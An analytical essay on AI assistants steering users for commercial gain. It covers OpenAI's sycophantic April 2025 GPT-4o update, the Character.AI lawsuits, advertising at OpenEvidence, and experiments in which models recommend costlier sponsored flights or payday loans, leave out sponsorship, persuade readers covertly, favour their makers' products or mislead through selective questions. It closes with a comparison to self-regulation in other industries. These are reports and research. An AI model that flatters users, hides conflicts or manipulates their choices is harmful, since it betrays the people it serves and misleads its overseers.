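Practice Fusion and American Airlines knew what their systems favoured, and so did Schwab if the SEC's findings are right. OpenAI's trouble with ChatGPT in April 2025 seems to have had a different cause. Under OpenAI's published guidelines, its models were not supposed to be sycophantic. On 25 April it released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, that flattered users excessively, encouraged their anger and doubts, and urged them on in impulsive decisions.

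OpenAI explained the cause in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). When training the update, it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI concluded that its changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway, and later called this the wrong decision. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

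OpenAI says nobody set out to make money from flattery, although a company has an obvious commercial interest in answers that users like. Outsiders cannot check how much weight each signal had, but OpenAI's account is still fairly credible because the company volunteered the embarrassing fact that it overruled its testers' doubts. The mistake is similar to that of the invented company that trained its drug assistant on doctors' reading time. OpenAI's conduct after the release is better evidence of good faith, since it withdrew a version that users had rated well and published the reason.

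It also helped that the flattery was blatant. Users noticed within days and posted examples online. A slightly too agreeable model might have seemed polite, and the ratings would have kept rewarding it.

Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, is much harder to judge. It sold subscriptions and advertising, so it had a financial interest in keeping people talking. But its chats carried a notice that everything the characters said was made up.

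In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She alleged that the company had designed its characters to make young users dependent on them, and that her son had had sexual and emotionally intense conversations with one. Other families brought similar suits. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of Garcia's claims proceed, which meant only that they would be valid if she could prove the facts she alleged. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had hired the company's founders and licensed its technology, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families.

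No court therefore decided whether the design contributed to the deaths, or whether anyone at the company had intended to make children dependent. Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025, thirteen months after Garcia sued. This counts in the company's favour, because the change was costly for a business built on conversation. But the company acted under pressure from lawsuits and regulators, so the decision is weaker evidence of good motives than it would have been in 2023.

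Character.AI announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. In early December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval, according to the company's notice, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The lawsuits came before the bankruptcy but did not necessarily cause it. The company says users' data will pass to the buyer, except data belonging to under-18s. Adults who trusted Character.AI when they confided in a character will soon have to trust the buyer, whose incentives may be different.

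### OpenEvidence and its advertisers

Nobody has made a comparable finding about OpenEvidence. It is the most important current test of whether a company can take drug manufacturers' money and still give doctors impartial answers.

OpenEvidence promises an "impenetrable separation" between adverts and answers. In its published policy, the company says that advertisers can never influence what the system tells doctors, that answers and adverts come from "fully unconnected systems", and that adverts are clearly labelled. The advertising guidelines date from August 2024, and the company reserves the right to change them at any time by posting a new version. The guidelines do not mention any outside check.

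The two systems are almost certainly connected in some way, because the company's guidelines allow contextual advertising. To show an advert for a diabetes drug beside a question about diabetes, the advertising system needs information about the question or the page. That need not affect the answer. Whether the company keeps its promise depends on whether information also passes from the advertising system to the answering system, for instance if records of which adverts doctors clicked were used to train or rank answers. An outsider can't tell from the policy whether this happens.

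OpenEvidence has a lot to gain from its advertisers. Sacra's *OpenEvidence*, an investment-research profile, estimates that the company's revenue reached an annual rate of $300 million in July 2026, twice the rate at the end of 2025. A study in the medical journal JAMA counted 703,265 monthly users by June, according to Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026). That is about $427 a year per monthly user, whereas ChatGPT's adverts bring in roughly a dollar per weekly user. Drug companies will pay a lot to reach people who write prescriptions. Sacra also reports gross margins of 90%, so OpenEvidence would be putting a lot of profit at risk if somebody could discover a breach.

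Doctors are not especially likely to notice a slightly biased answer. The JAMA study covered about 271 million questions from 952,008 American clinicians. Depending on the specialty, between 35% and 88% of the questions were outside the clinician's own field, where such bias is hardest to recognise. Gizmodo's *Your Doctor Is Most Likely Consulting This Free AI Chatbot, Report Says* reports that most of the doctors NBC News asked said they opened the sources behind an answer only when the result was unexpected. A recommendation for a well-known drug that suits the patient would rarely be unexpected, so most of them would rarely check its sources.

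Researchers have mostly studied questions other than whether companies steer users for profit. In *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) examined how OpenEvidence judges the urgency of a patient's condition. This is a useful safety test because an earlier study had found that ChatGPT Health, a consumer assistant, underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of true emergencies. But advertisers have little stake in whether a patient goes to hospital tonight or sees a doctor next week.

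They have a much larger stake in the choice of treatment, which accounted for 33.1% of physicians' questions in the JAMA study, compared with 13.9% for diagnosis. *OpenEvidence* (2026), a French account of the study, notes that most published evaluations of such tools nevertheless concern diagnosis and medical examinations. The JAMA study did not measure the accuracy of the answers or their effect on patients. Three of its authors work for OpenEvidence, and the JAMA Network licenses content to the company.

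As of early December 2026, nobody outside OpenEvidence appears to have published a test of whether advertising affects its answers. The experiment in which drug adverts changed models' recommendations used general-purpose models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and the researchers put the advert directly before the question. If OpenEvidence keeps adverts out of its model's input, as it says it does, that result does not apply to it.

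Some critics object to the arrangement even if the separation holds. In a JAMA Viewpoint of June 2026, Singh and Mello discussed advertising in clinical decision tools, which can appear beside material that earns doctors continuing education credit. EBSCO's *Are physicians easy prey?* compares this with the drug-company lunches and sponsored courses of earlier decades. It cites the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which recommends that journals not sell adverts to appear beside articles about the same product. EBSCO argues that some AI tools now do the equivalent, and urges doctors not to use tools that carry drug adverts.

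EBSCO sells a competing product, so it would profit if doctors took that advice. It also has its own clinical database, so it is well placed to check OpenEvidence's answers against the literature for a bias towards sponsors, but its article doesn't include such a comparison. Its argument about the placement of adverts is reasonable, but an advert beside an answer can influence a doctor even if it had no effect on the answer.

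OpenEvidence most closely resembles Practice Fusion in its business model. The free hospital integration that Hughes reported now also lets OpenEvidence work inside the patient's record, as Practice Fusion did. But Practice Fusion sold sponsors influence over its medical content, which OpenEvidence promises never to do. No public evidence shows that it has broken that promise.

### The companies nobody hears about

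We can't estimate how often companies act in bad faith by counting scandals, because the number of companies exposed depends on both how many steer their users and how likely each one is to be caught. On average, four companies would be exposed if eight were guilty and the chance of detection was 50%, or if 400 were guilty and the chance was 1%. To turn either figure into a rate, we would also need to know how many companies could have steered their users but didn't.

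The known cases are also unusual. Sabre's victims were airlines that could afford lawyers, and ChatGPT's flattery was obvious to anyone who used it. Practice Fusion discussed the expected sales with its sponsor, and Schwab had analysed how much holding cash would cost its clients. Investigators would find much less evidence at a company that never studied the effects of a profitable setting.

Honest companies are even harder to count. If another seller of medical record software turned down an offer from an opioid manufacturer, the only evidence may be a private email. Public refusals are easier to find, but the motives behind them are unclear. Anthropic's decision to keep adverts out of Claude may be sincere, but it is also a selling point.

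Practice Fusion's agreement with prosecutors required it to report any evidence of kickbacks at other health-record software companies, which is one of the few ways to learn about unexposed cases. The Justice Department called the prosecution its first criminal action against a health-record software company. Such kickbacks may have been rare, or prosecutors may never have looked for them before.

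## How readily do AI models favour a sponsor, and do users notice?

Court cases and settlements cover only companies that were caught, but experiments can fill part of that gap. A researcher gives an AI model the kind of instructions a company with a sponsor might write, then counts how often the model puts the sponsor ahead of the user.

### Booking a flight to Mumbai

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 models act as travel assistants on a flight-booking website. A user wants to fly from New York to Mumbai that day, and the model can choose between two flights with similar schedules. One costs between $1,200 and $1,500, and its airline pays the website a commission. The other costs about half as much, and its airline pays no commission.

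In the system prompt, the researchers asked the model to "prioritize displaying flights" from three sponsoring airlines. They drew the sponsors at random for each trial, so a model's preference for a particular airline could not explain the results. They ran 100 trials for each combination of model, type of user and reasoning level (for most models, with and without step-by-step reasoning before answering).

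Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. Two other wordings of the instruction made no significant difference.

Wu and colleagues see the instruction as a suggestion that leaves the decision to the model. That reading is a little generous, since an employee who got the same note from a manager would probably treat it as an order. But the note only covers display, so a model could have obeyed it by listing the sponsored flight first and then recommending the cheaper one.

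On average, models also recommended the sponsored flight more often to users who seemed well off, such as a neurosurgeon (64.1% of the time), than to users who seemed poorer (48.6%). The two groups had different reasons for travelling, however, which may explain some of the gap. The well-off users were going to a concert or visiting friends, while the poorer ones had to deal with a landlord or a relative whose care had fallen through.

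A later replication by Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), *Just Ask for a Table*, separated these factors for one old model, GPT-3.5, by stating the user's wealth and the website's commission outright. With a 1% commission, GPT-3.5 recommended the sponsored flight in 15% of trials when the user had $500 and in 93% when the user had $200,000. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate by at most seven percentage points. The model favoured the sponsor because the prompt asked it to, largely regardless of how much the website would earn.

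When the user had only enough money for the cheaper ticket, the models in Wu and colleagues' study still recommended the more expensive sponsored one 21.4% of the time on average.

The results were worse for payday loans, which are short-term, high-cost loans that can trap borrowers in debt. Wu and colleagues told ten models to promote well-known payday lenders when "doing so is necessary for the user's benefit", then had a user in serious financial trouble ask for advice. Nine of the models recommended the lenders in at least 60% of their answers, while the tenth, Claude 4.5 Opus, did so in at most 1%.

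Obedience doesn't fully explain this. Such a loan seldom benefits someone in that position, so a model that followed the instruction exactly would usually have left the lenders out. Maier and colleagues found much the same with other models. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mentioned payday lending in all 200 trials, and ten open models, whose weights anyone can download, did so in 958 out of 1,000. They counted mentions with a keyword search, which would also include replies warning against the loans. After reading 30 replies, they put that error below 2%, but the sample is too small to rule out a somewhat larger one.

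Wu and colleagues also tested whether models disclose sponsorship. The user asked to book a flight with a particular airline that was not a sponsor. Grok 4.1 Fast brought up the sponsored alternative every time, and GPT-5.1 did so in more than 80% of trials. The researchers detected no false statements about prices, flight times or stops. But when models mentioned the sponsored flight, they omitted the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. Claude 4.5 Opus, the most restrained model in the other tests, omitted it at least 95% of the time.

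Neither the system prompt nor the user had asked about sponsorship, so the models may have omitted it by default rather than to hide it, though the user is equally uninformed either way. The 65% figure is also rough because another AI model graded the answers. When Maier and colleagues had three models grade the same 1,000 replies from their own trials, one flagged hidden sponsorship in 5% and the other two in about a third.

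### Asking for a neutral comparison

Maier and colleagues then looked for a way ordinary users could counter this. In their version of the flight test, the ten open models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials, and the two OpenAI models in 53%. When the researchers added a short request to the user's message, asking the model to list every flight in a neutral comparison table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one, the rates fell to 1% and zero, respectively.

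The request for a table also included a rule for choosing a flight, and most of the effect probably comes from that rule, although the paper's title credits the table. A request that gave the model the rule about the cheapest acceptable flight, without asking for a table, cut the rates to 2.4% and 6.5%. Asking the model to ignore any instruction to favour sponsors worked about as well. Asking it to act as an independent travel adviser was much less effective and barely changed the results for two of the open models.

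The user's request for a table also reduced GPT-4o's rate more than the website's own attempt at fairness. A system prompt telling the model to act only in the customer's interest reduced the rate from 45% to 26%, while the request for a table reduced it to zero.

To use this remedy, users have to suspect that a sponsor is involved, know what to ask for, and have a simple rule for choosing. Choosing the cheapest is a good rule for similar flights, but a doctor who asked for the cheapest acceptable drug would be leaving the model to decide which drugs are acceptable, which is the difficult medical judgement.

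The model also has to be given the better option. In the experiment, it was always given both flights. If a company's search program had already removed the cheaper flight, the model could draw up a neutral table of the remaining options and the user would still not see the cheaper one. The remedy does little for the person in financial trouble, who is not comparing a list of offers. Maier and colleagues conclude that only safety training of the model itself can help in that case.

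### Two thousand readers choose a book

The flight tests measured what models recommend, but not whether people would take the advice. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments on 2,012 Americans who read ebooks. Both were preregistered, meaning the researchers recorded their predictions and methods beforehand.

Each participant chose one book from a catalogue of about 5,500. The software picked a random fifth of the books it showed and secretly marked them as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time. Some participants used an ordinary search page, while others talked to a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

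| How participants looked for a book | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listing sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot showing sponsored books first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

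Replacing the search page with a chatbot did not by itself significantly change the share of people who chose a sponsored book, but telling the chatbot to persuade them nearly tripled it. The effect did not differ significantly among the five models, even though one was Claude Opus 4.5, which had often declined to push the expensive flight. Steering a reader from one novel to another of similar price may conflict less with Claude's training.

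The fall from 61.2% to 55.5% with the warning and labels was not statistically significant, and given the size of the groups, the true effect could be anything from nothing to a drop of about twelve points. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the label on the book without connecting it to the chatbot's arguments for the book. This problem matters less when a company keeps adverts separate from the chatbot's answers, as OpenAI says it does in ChatGPT. The chatbot with neutral descriptions is closer to that arrangement, and it shifted few choices.

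Qiu and Mei cite experiments by Allouah and colleagues in which AI agents that shop on a person's behalf penalised products labelled "Sponsored" but favoured those the platform endorsed. A seller dealing with these agents would therefore rather pay for an endorsement than for a labelled advert.

After choosing, participants said whether they had noticed any bias. Those who had noticed some then named the books they thought the system had promoted. Each person's detection score was the share of those books that were actually sponsored, or zero if they had noticed no bias. When the chatbot was concealing its aim, 14.6% of participants reported bias and about two-thirds of the books they named were sponsored, so the average score was 9.5%.

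A company with millions of customers might escape exposure even if one user in ten notices the bias. Judging by the published scores, about 12% of the people using the search page also reported bias, and they were right only a quarter of the time. Complaints about a secretly persuasive chatbot would therefore be only slightly more common than complaints about an ordinary list of results, and a company could plausibly dismiss them as routine.

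Concealment roughly halved both the sponsor's gain from steering and the detection score. Compared with the search page, the openly persuasive chatbot raised sponsored choices by about 39 points and the secretive one by 18. If the risk of exposure depends on how many users notice, a company would not clearly profit from telling its chatbot to be subtle.

The chatbots rarely made things up. They described sponsored books at greater length and added caveats and warnings about the others. Users were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot cast doubt on the alternatives, although the researchers did not test this tactic separately.

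It is harder to say whether participants were worse off. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so on average they were as good as the rest. Participants could swap their book for a dollar, and between 30% and 39% kept the book in every condition, with no significant differences. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the persuaded participants genuinely wanted their books. But most participants preferred the dollar, so many may not have cared much which book they got. People might resist persuasion more when choosing a mortgage or a medicine.

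A smaller experiment did measure a cost to users. Zac and Gal gave 265 people €15 each to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and let them keep the change. Those who used a chatbot spent more than those who used ordinary search. The increase was largest, at more than €1, with a version of ChatGPT that the researchers had told to steer people towards more expensive products. The clothes had no better customer ratings. Participants did not notice the steering, even though chatbot users reported lower trust than search users.

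### Bias that nobody asked for

People in Zac and Gal's experiment also spent more with the ordinary versions of ChatGPT and Gemini, which had no instruction to raise the bill. The researchers say this is because Amazon's search favours bestsellers, while chatbots favour established brands, which often charge more for the name.

*Incumbent Advantage* (2026) examined this preference for famous brands in three commercial models. When products otherwise looked identical, the models always recommended the well-known brands. The preference disappeared when the descriptions contained any difference in quality. An endorsement by an authority could also overcome it, and had the same effect as a real improvement of only 0.17 points in a product's rating.

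Drug adverts also seem to have the most influence when the options are similarly good. In the drug-advertising experiment reported by Shryock, the advertised drug gained mostly when the drugs were clinically equivalent. The advert moved roughly one recommendation in eight to its drug, even though nobody had told the models to favour the advertiser.

Models also favour the companies that made them. Dubash and Friedler (2026, *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations*) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to rank competing AI products for tasks such as coding and mathematics, then compared the rankings with the products' benchmark scores. On average, the models ranked their own makers' products 0.2 positions higher than the scores justified, or one place in every five rankings. OpenAI's models showed the strongest bias.

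That effect is small, but all three companies' models erred in their makers' favour. This need not be deliberate, since a developer's training data may contain more about its own products than about anyone else's. Benchmarks are also an imperfect guide to which product is best for a particular task.

*Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots*, a review of such studies, cites another study in which models writing software silently replaced a service the user had specified. In consumer health, the review found only two relevant studies, and neither demonstrated systematic commercial steering. Two studies are weak evidence of how common such steering is.

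There is also some evidence that general assistants rarely urge users to buy. Tannenbaum (2026), in *ChatGPT Can't Sell*, searched the first answers to 279 apparent requests for buying advice from older conversations with OpenAI's models. None contained a phrase such as "add to cart" or "book a demo". In a set of 2026 test questions, GPT-5.4 never used such phrases when asked for a recommendation, but it used them in about 10% of answers when the question itself mentioned buying or booking.

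This is weak evidence of good faith. As the flight tests showed, a model can favour a sponsor without saying "add to cart". Tannenbaum's firm also has commercial ties to Javo, an AI sales agent, so it benefits if people believe ChatGPT can't sell. Still, the finding is consistent with how the neutral chatbot behaved in the book experiment. Without instructions to sell, these assistants mostly compare and describe products.

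Tannenbaum also told a small model, GPT-5-nano, to act as a sales representative. In five invented cases, it proposed a next step, such as a trial or a reservation, every time, compared with twice as a general assistant. It chose the right product no more often than it did as an assistant. It recommended a 24-month contract to one customer who might outgrow an office within six months. Five cases are far too few to estimate how often this would happen.

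### Instruction and training

*ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, an article on the travel blog View from the Wing, argues that the flight tests show only that models follow instructions, which is good for safety, and not that any real chatbot steers its users.

The researchers wrote the system prompts themselves, so their findings are not evidence of what OpenAI or a booking website writes in its own. The results do show that a line in the system prompt is often enough to make a model favour a sponsor. If one model favoured the sponsor too rarely, a company could choose another, since the rates ranged from 28% to 83% across models.

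The first part is less convincing, because the models did not follow all instructions equally well. Wu and colleagues also told models to act only in the customer's interest. Many then recommended the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini usually recommended it more often, in many cases in over 90% of trials. So even a company that sincerely tells its assistant to put customers first needs to test whether the assistant does so.

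These results are also ageing, since developers have replaced several of the models. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the flight test on the models of late 2026. The closest study is a small simulation with OpenAI's gpt-6-sol in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026). One copy of the model asked a simulated shopper a single question, and a second copy, which had no information about the sponsor, used the answer to choose between two products.

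When Li told the model only that the platform would benefit from one of the products and that the model should remain helpful, the sponsored product won 40% of the time, the same as with a neutral instruction. The share rose to 70% when Li told the model to ask about the sponsor's main advantage and leave out the competitor's.

One of Li's examples shows how a shopper can be misled without anyone lying. Headphones B are much more comfortable than headphones A, but A are far better on the feature the shopper cares about most. Their batteries are equally good. One model asks whether comfort or battery life matters more. The shopper truthfully answers comfort, so a second model, which has no bias towards the sponsor, recommends B.

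Li's mild instruction only mentioned the platform's interest, whereas Wu and colleagues asked for priority, so the comparison doesn't show that newer models resist mild commercial pressure. Li also cites *Whom Do AI Agents Work For?*, a 2026 study by Wadi and Ma that varied whom a shopping agent was acting for. According to its subtitle, the assigned role induces sponsorship bias, so a company might be able to bias an agent without naming a favoured product.

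A model's obedience to a prompt is poor evidence of which preferences a company has trained into it. An honest developer's model may recommend the sponsored flight because it was trained to follow its deployer's instructions, while a model that turns down every sponsor could still have been trained to favour its developer's own products.

Claude 4.5 Opus almost never recommended the payday lenders, though it had the same prompt as the other models, most likely because its training made it weigh the harm to the user. A developer can therefore give users some protection against the companies that build on its model. That protection may not last if a company fine-tunes the model further, which none of these experiments tested.

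Training a model with a reward that included advertising income could also bias it differently from prompting. GPT-3.5 almost ignored the size of the commission when the prompt stated it, but this training would push a model towards whichever answers earned the most, whether or not anyone told it what they earned. Asking for a neutral table might also be less effective, because the trained preference could influence which products and columns the model included. Wu and colleagues used only prompts and left reward-based training to future work.

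The closest thing to a real-world test of commercial training comes from a company that sells the trained agent. Tannenbaum summarises a separate field study of Javo, which its developers trained on 4.6 million commercial conversations. The study covered 100 websites and 14.8 million visits. Among visitors who engaged with the agent, Javo turned 21.6% more into customers than a leading general model with the same interface, tools and guardrails. If the company's figures are right, the training made Javo better at winning customers than a general model in the same sales setting.

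Higher sales don't prove that customers were steered badly, since a good salesman also sells more by finding them the right product. The study reports on returns, complaints and cancellations as safety checks. These would catch purchases that customers came to regret, but not worse choices that customers never recognised as worse.

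## When have other industries policed themselves well?

Engineers at a company and its rivals know what to look for, so they could keep the company honest when its customers never recognise a worse choice. The chemical, nuclear and aircraft industries have all relied on insiders like these to protect the public, with very different results.

### Chemical companies and Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the whole chemical industry's reputation suffered. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and polls showed that most people did not distinguish between companies. In 1989 the industry's trade association created Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt.

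The programme set out ten principles and more than 100 management practices for companies to follow, but not the results they had to achieve. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but it set its own target, and using less office paper could count. Each year it assessed its own progress and its chief executive signed the result, but no outsider had to check it. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the programme, but in the first decade it never did.

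*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the programme reduced pollution. American factories must report their releases of toxic chemicals to the government, so King and Lenox could compare members with non-members. Their data covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the firms were members in 1990, but they were large, and members owned about a third of the plants.

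King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, using the official limits above which a spill counts as an emergency. The limit is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for rubbing alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally release, and scored each plant by how far its releases were above or below that amount.

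Members were dirtier than comparable companies and improved more slowly. But when King and Lenox looked only at changes within each firm, membership no longer had a statistically significant effect. The study is therefore good evidence that the programme failed to speed up improvement, and weaker evidence that it slowed improvement. Members may also have looked dirtier because they reported their releases more carefully.

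After 1990, members of the programme went on improving at about the same rate as before, while non-members' improvement sped up. The industry's total emissions fell by nearly half, which would have made the programme look like a success to anyone who saw only the total. King and Lenox suggest that some companies joined for protection. A polluter could point to its membership after an accident, and outsiders found it harder to tell clean companies from dirty ones when all had signed the same code.

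King and Lenox thought that self-regulation might need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders". From 2005 the programme required members to be certified by an outside auditor. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that, on average, certification had no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 plants over the same years and found no statistically significant effect on accidents either.

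One likely reason is that the auditors certify a company's management system, and a plant can have one without polluting any less. An AI company could similarly be certified for its written policy on sponsors and the committee that oversees it, while its ranking code still gave sponsors' studies a boost.

### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission urged the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards, and by the end of the year the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

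About every two years, an INPO team spends roughly two weeks at each plant. The team includes engineers from other utilities, who know what a well-run control room looks like. They watch operators at work, examine records and question managers. INPO then grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5 (worst).

A poor grade from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is embarrassing and expensive. INPO presents each plant's results at a meeting of the industry's chief executives. The utilities' jointly owned insurer requires INPO membership and considers the grades when it sets premiums. Federal law also requires every reactor operator to contribute to compensation if an accident at any American reactor costs more than that plant's own insurance covers.

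Joseph Rees titled his 1994 study of INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because one operator's accident could ruin all the others. He credits INPO with greatly improving safety, but his account also shows how much INPO depended on the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, to little effect. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's directors that the managers' recovery plan was inadequate, and senior executives left. King and Lenox quote Rees's description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet" when they explain why INPO succeeded where Responsible Care did not. They add that INPO had few members and that regulation limited competition between them.

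Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two in the early 1990s. But the NRC also tightened its rules in those years, and every American operator belonged to INPO, so Rees had no non-members to compare them with. His evidence that self-regulation caused the decline is therefore weaker than King and Lenox's evidence that Responsible Care brought no improvement.

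The consumer group Public Citizen objected to INPO's secrecy. INPO gave its reports to the NRC on condition that they stayed confidential, and argued that plant staff would be less candid if the public could read them. Public Citizen's energy project sued for copies and lost in a federal appeals court in 1992, so people living near a reactor could not find out what grade it had. Inspectors from both INPO and the NRC also missed years of corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a football into the reactor's steel lid.

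### Boeing's staff as the government's inspectors

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, has never had enough engineers to check every part of a new design, so it has long let manufacturers' employees do some of the checking. From 2009 Boeing had especially broad authority to do this. About 1,500 of its employees could approve designs and test results for the FAA, and an FAA office of fewer than fifty people oversaw them. The arrangement was defensible because Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft best, much of the work was routine, and American airlines had an excellent safety record.

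The 737 MAX had new software called MCAS, which automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. Boeing originally told the FAA that MCAS would operate only at high speed and would move part of the tail by up to 0.6 degrees. During flight tests in 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move that part of the tail by 2.5 degrees, about four times as far. MCAS relied on a single sensor and could activate repeatedly. By late 2016, the FAA had delegated nearly nine in ten of the aircraft's certification plans to Boeing, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

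Boeing kept important facts from its regulator, the FAA. The House transportation committee's *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, a result he judged "catastrophic". Several Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf knew about the session, but the FAA did not. In 2017 Boeing discovered that a warning meant to tell pilots when two sensors disagreed did not work on most MAX aircraft, but it told the FAA only after a MAX had crashed.

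Boeing also persuaded the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The officials responsible for pilot training did not know that the system now operated at low speed. In a 2021 agreement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived those officials about this. A jury acquitted one of the pilots of fraud in 2022.

Two MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both times, a faulty sensor reading had set off MCAS. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet could have about fifteen more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and grounded them only after the second crash, when most other countries had already done so.

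The FAA therefore had the power to intervene throughout. But a review by American and foreign aviation authorities found that the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments, through separate groups, so hardly anyone there could see how dangerous the whole system was. The employees who could have told the FAA had reason to keep quiet. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure.

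Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare two sensors, activate only once per event and let pilots overpower it. A law passed in December 2020 requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, gives the FAA a say over which employees do delegated work, and penalises managers who interfere with those employees. An expert panel set up under that law reported in 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced but not eliminated opportunities for retaliation. The FAA still delegates work to Boeing. It took back the final safety check of each new MAX in 2019, but let Boeing resume part of that work in September 2025.

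The crashes cost Boeing more than $20 billion by most estimates, so it had a strong financial interest in preventing them. Even so, its engineers' warnings did not reach the regulator.

### What specialised AI has and lacks

| Condition | Responsible Care | Nuclear operators | Boeing | Specialised AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable results | Public emissions data | Shutdown figures and private grades | Test results, some withheld | Possible, but seldom published |
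| Shared damage | Mostly to reputation | To reputation and finances | Limited, since a rival could gain | Weak when steering is hidden |
| Power to punish | Expulsion, unused in the first decade | Embarrassment and higher premiums | The FAA could refuse approval | Mostly lost contracts |
| Regulator able to step in | Not involved in the programme | Strong | Strong, but badly informed | Depends on the field |

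A biased recommendation is much harder to notice than a reactor accident, which is a serious objection to relying on any of these examples. But INPO identified badly run plants without waiting for accidents, by counting smaller events such as unplanned shutdowns. An AI industry body could similarly count how often a system recommends a sponsor's product when an equally good alternative is available.

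Suppose such a body gave a drug assistant 10,000 test cases in which two drugs suited the patient equally. If an honest assistant would name the sponsor's drug half the time, chance would usually move that figure by about half a percentage point. A rise to 55% would be unmistakable, whereas a doctor would need more than three years to notice it. With the company's cooperation, the body could also remove all information about sponsors and compare the assistant's answers.

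This measure would be easier to dispute than a shutdown, because experts must first agree on which drugs suit a patient equally well. A company could also recognise the test cases, or change its system prompt afterwards. Even so, the count would be much better evidence than Responsible Care's annual self-assessments.

Shared damage is harder to reproduce among AI companies. Nuclear operators inspected one another to protect themselves from the next Three Mile Island. A company that sells ad-free AI can gain customers if a rival turns out to favour sponsors, so it has little reason to help that rival improve. Steering also damages no one's reputation if nobody discovers it. A trade association can make things worse, because, as King and Lenox point out, it can protect its members' shared reputation by changing public perceptions rather than the members' conduct.

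The companies would also need a way to punish a member that cheated. Trade associations often can't impose explicit penalties, because competition law limits what rivals may agree. Customers and insurers have more freedom to penalise a company. A hospital group could refuse to buy from any company that had not passed the industry's tests, and an insurer could charge such a company higher premiums, as the nuclear operators' insurer did with badly run plants.

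Whether a regulator could step in depends on what the system does. Companies selling automated investment advice in the United States already answer to the SEC, which obtained internal analyses from Schwab that Schwab's clients could not get. Shopping assistants have no regulator that inspects them regularly and can shut them down, as the NRC can with nuclear plants. The 737 MAX case also shows that the legal power to step in is of little use if the regulator depends on the company to tell it when to do so.

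### A FINRA for AI

The leading AI companies have chosen a model of self-regulation from finance, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms, which pay for it. Federal law requires nearly all firms that deal with the public to belong, so they cannot simply leave. FINRA can fine them or expel them from the business, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises FINRA.

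In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an AI version in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The federal government would oversee it, and the industry would provide most of its funding. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. At first, companies with the most capable models would volunteer them for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, passing them could become a legal requirement for selling such a model in the United States. Hassabis also wanted the body to develop secret tests, so that companies could not train their models to pass them.

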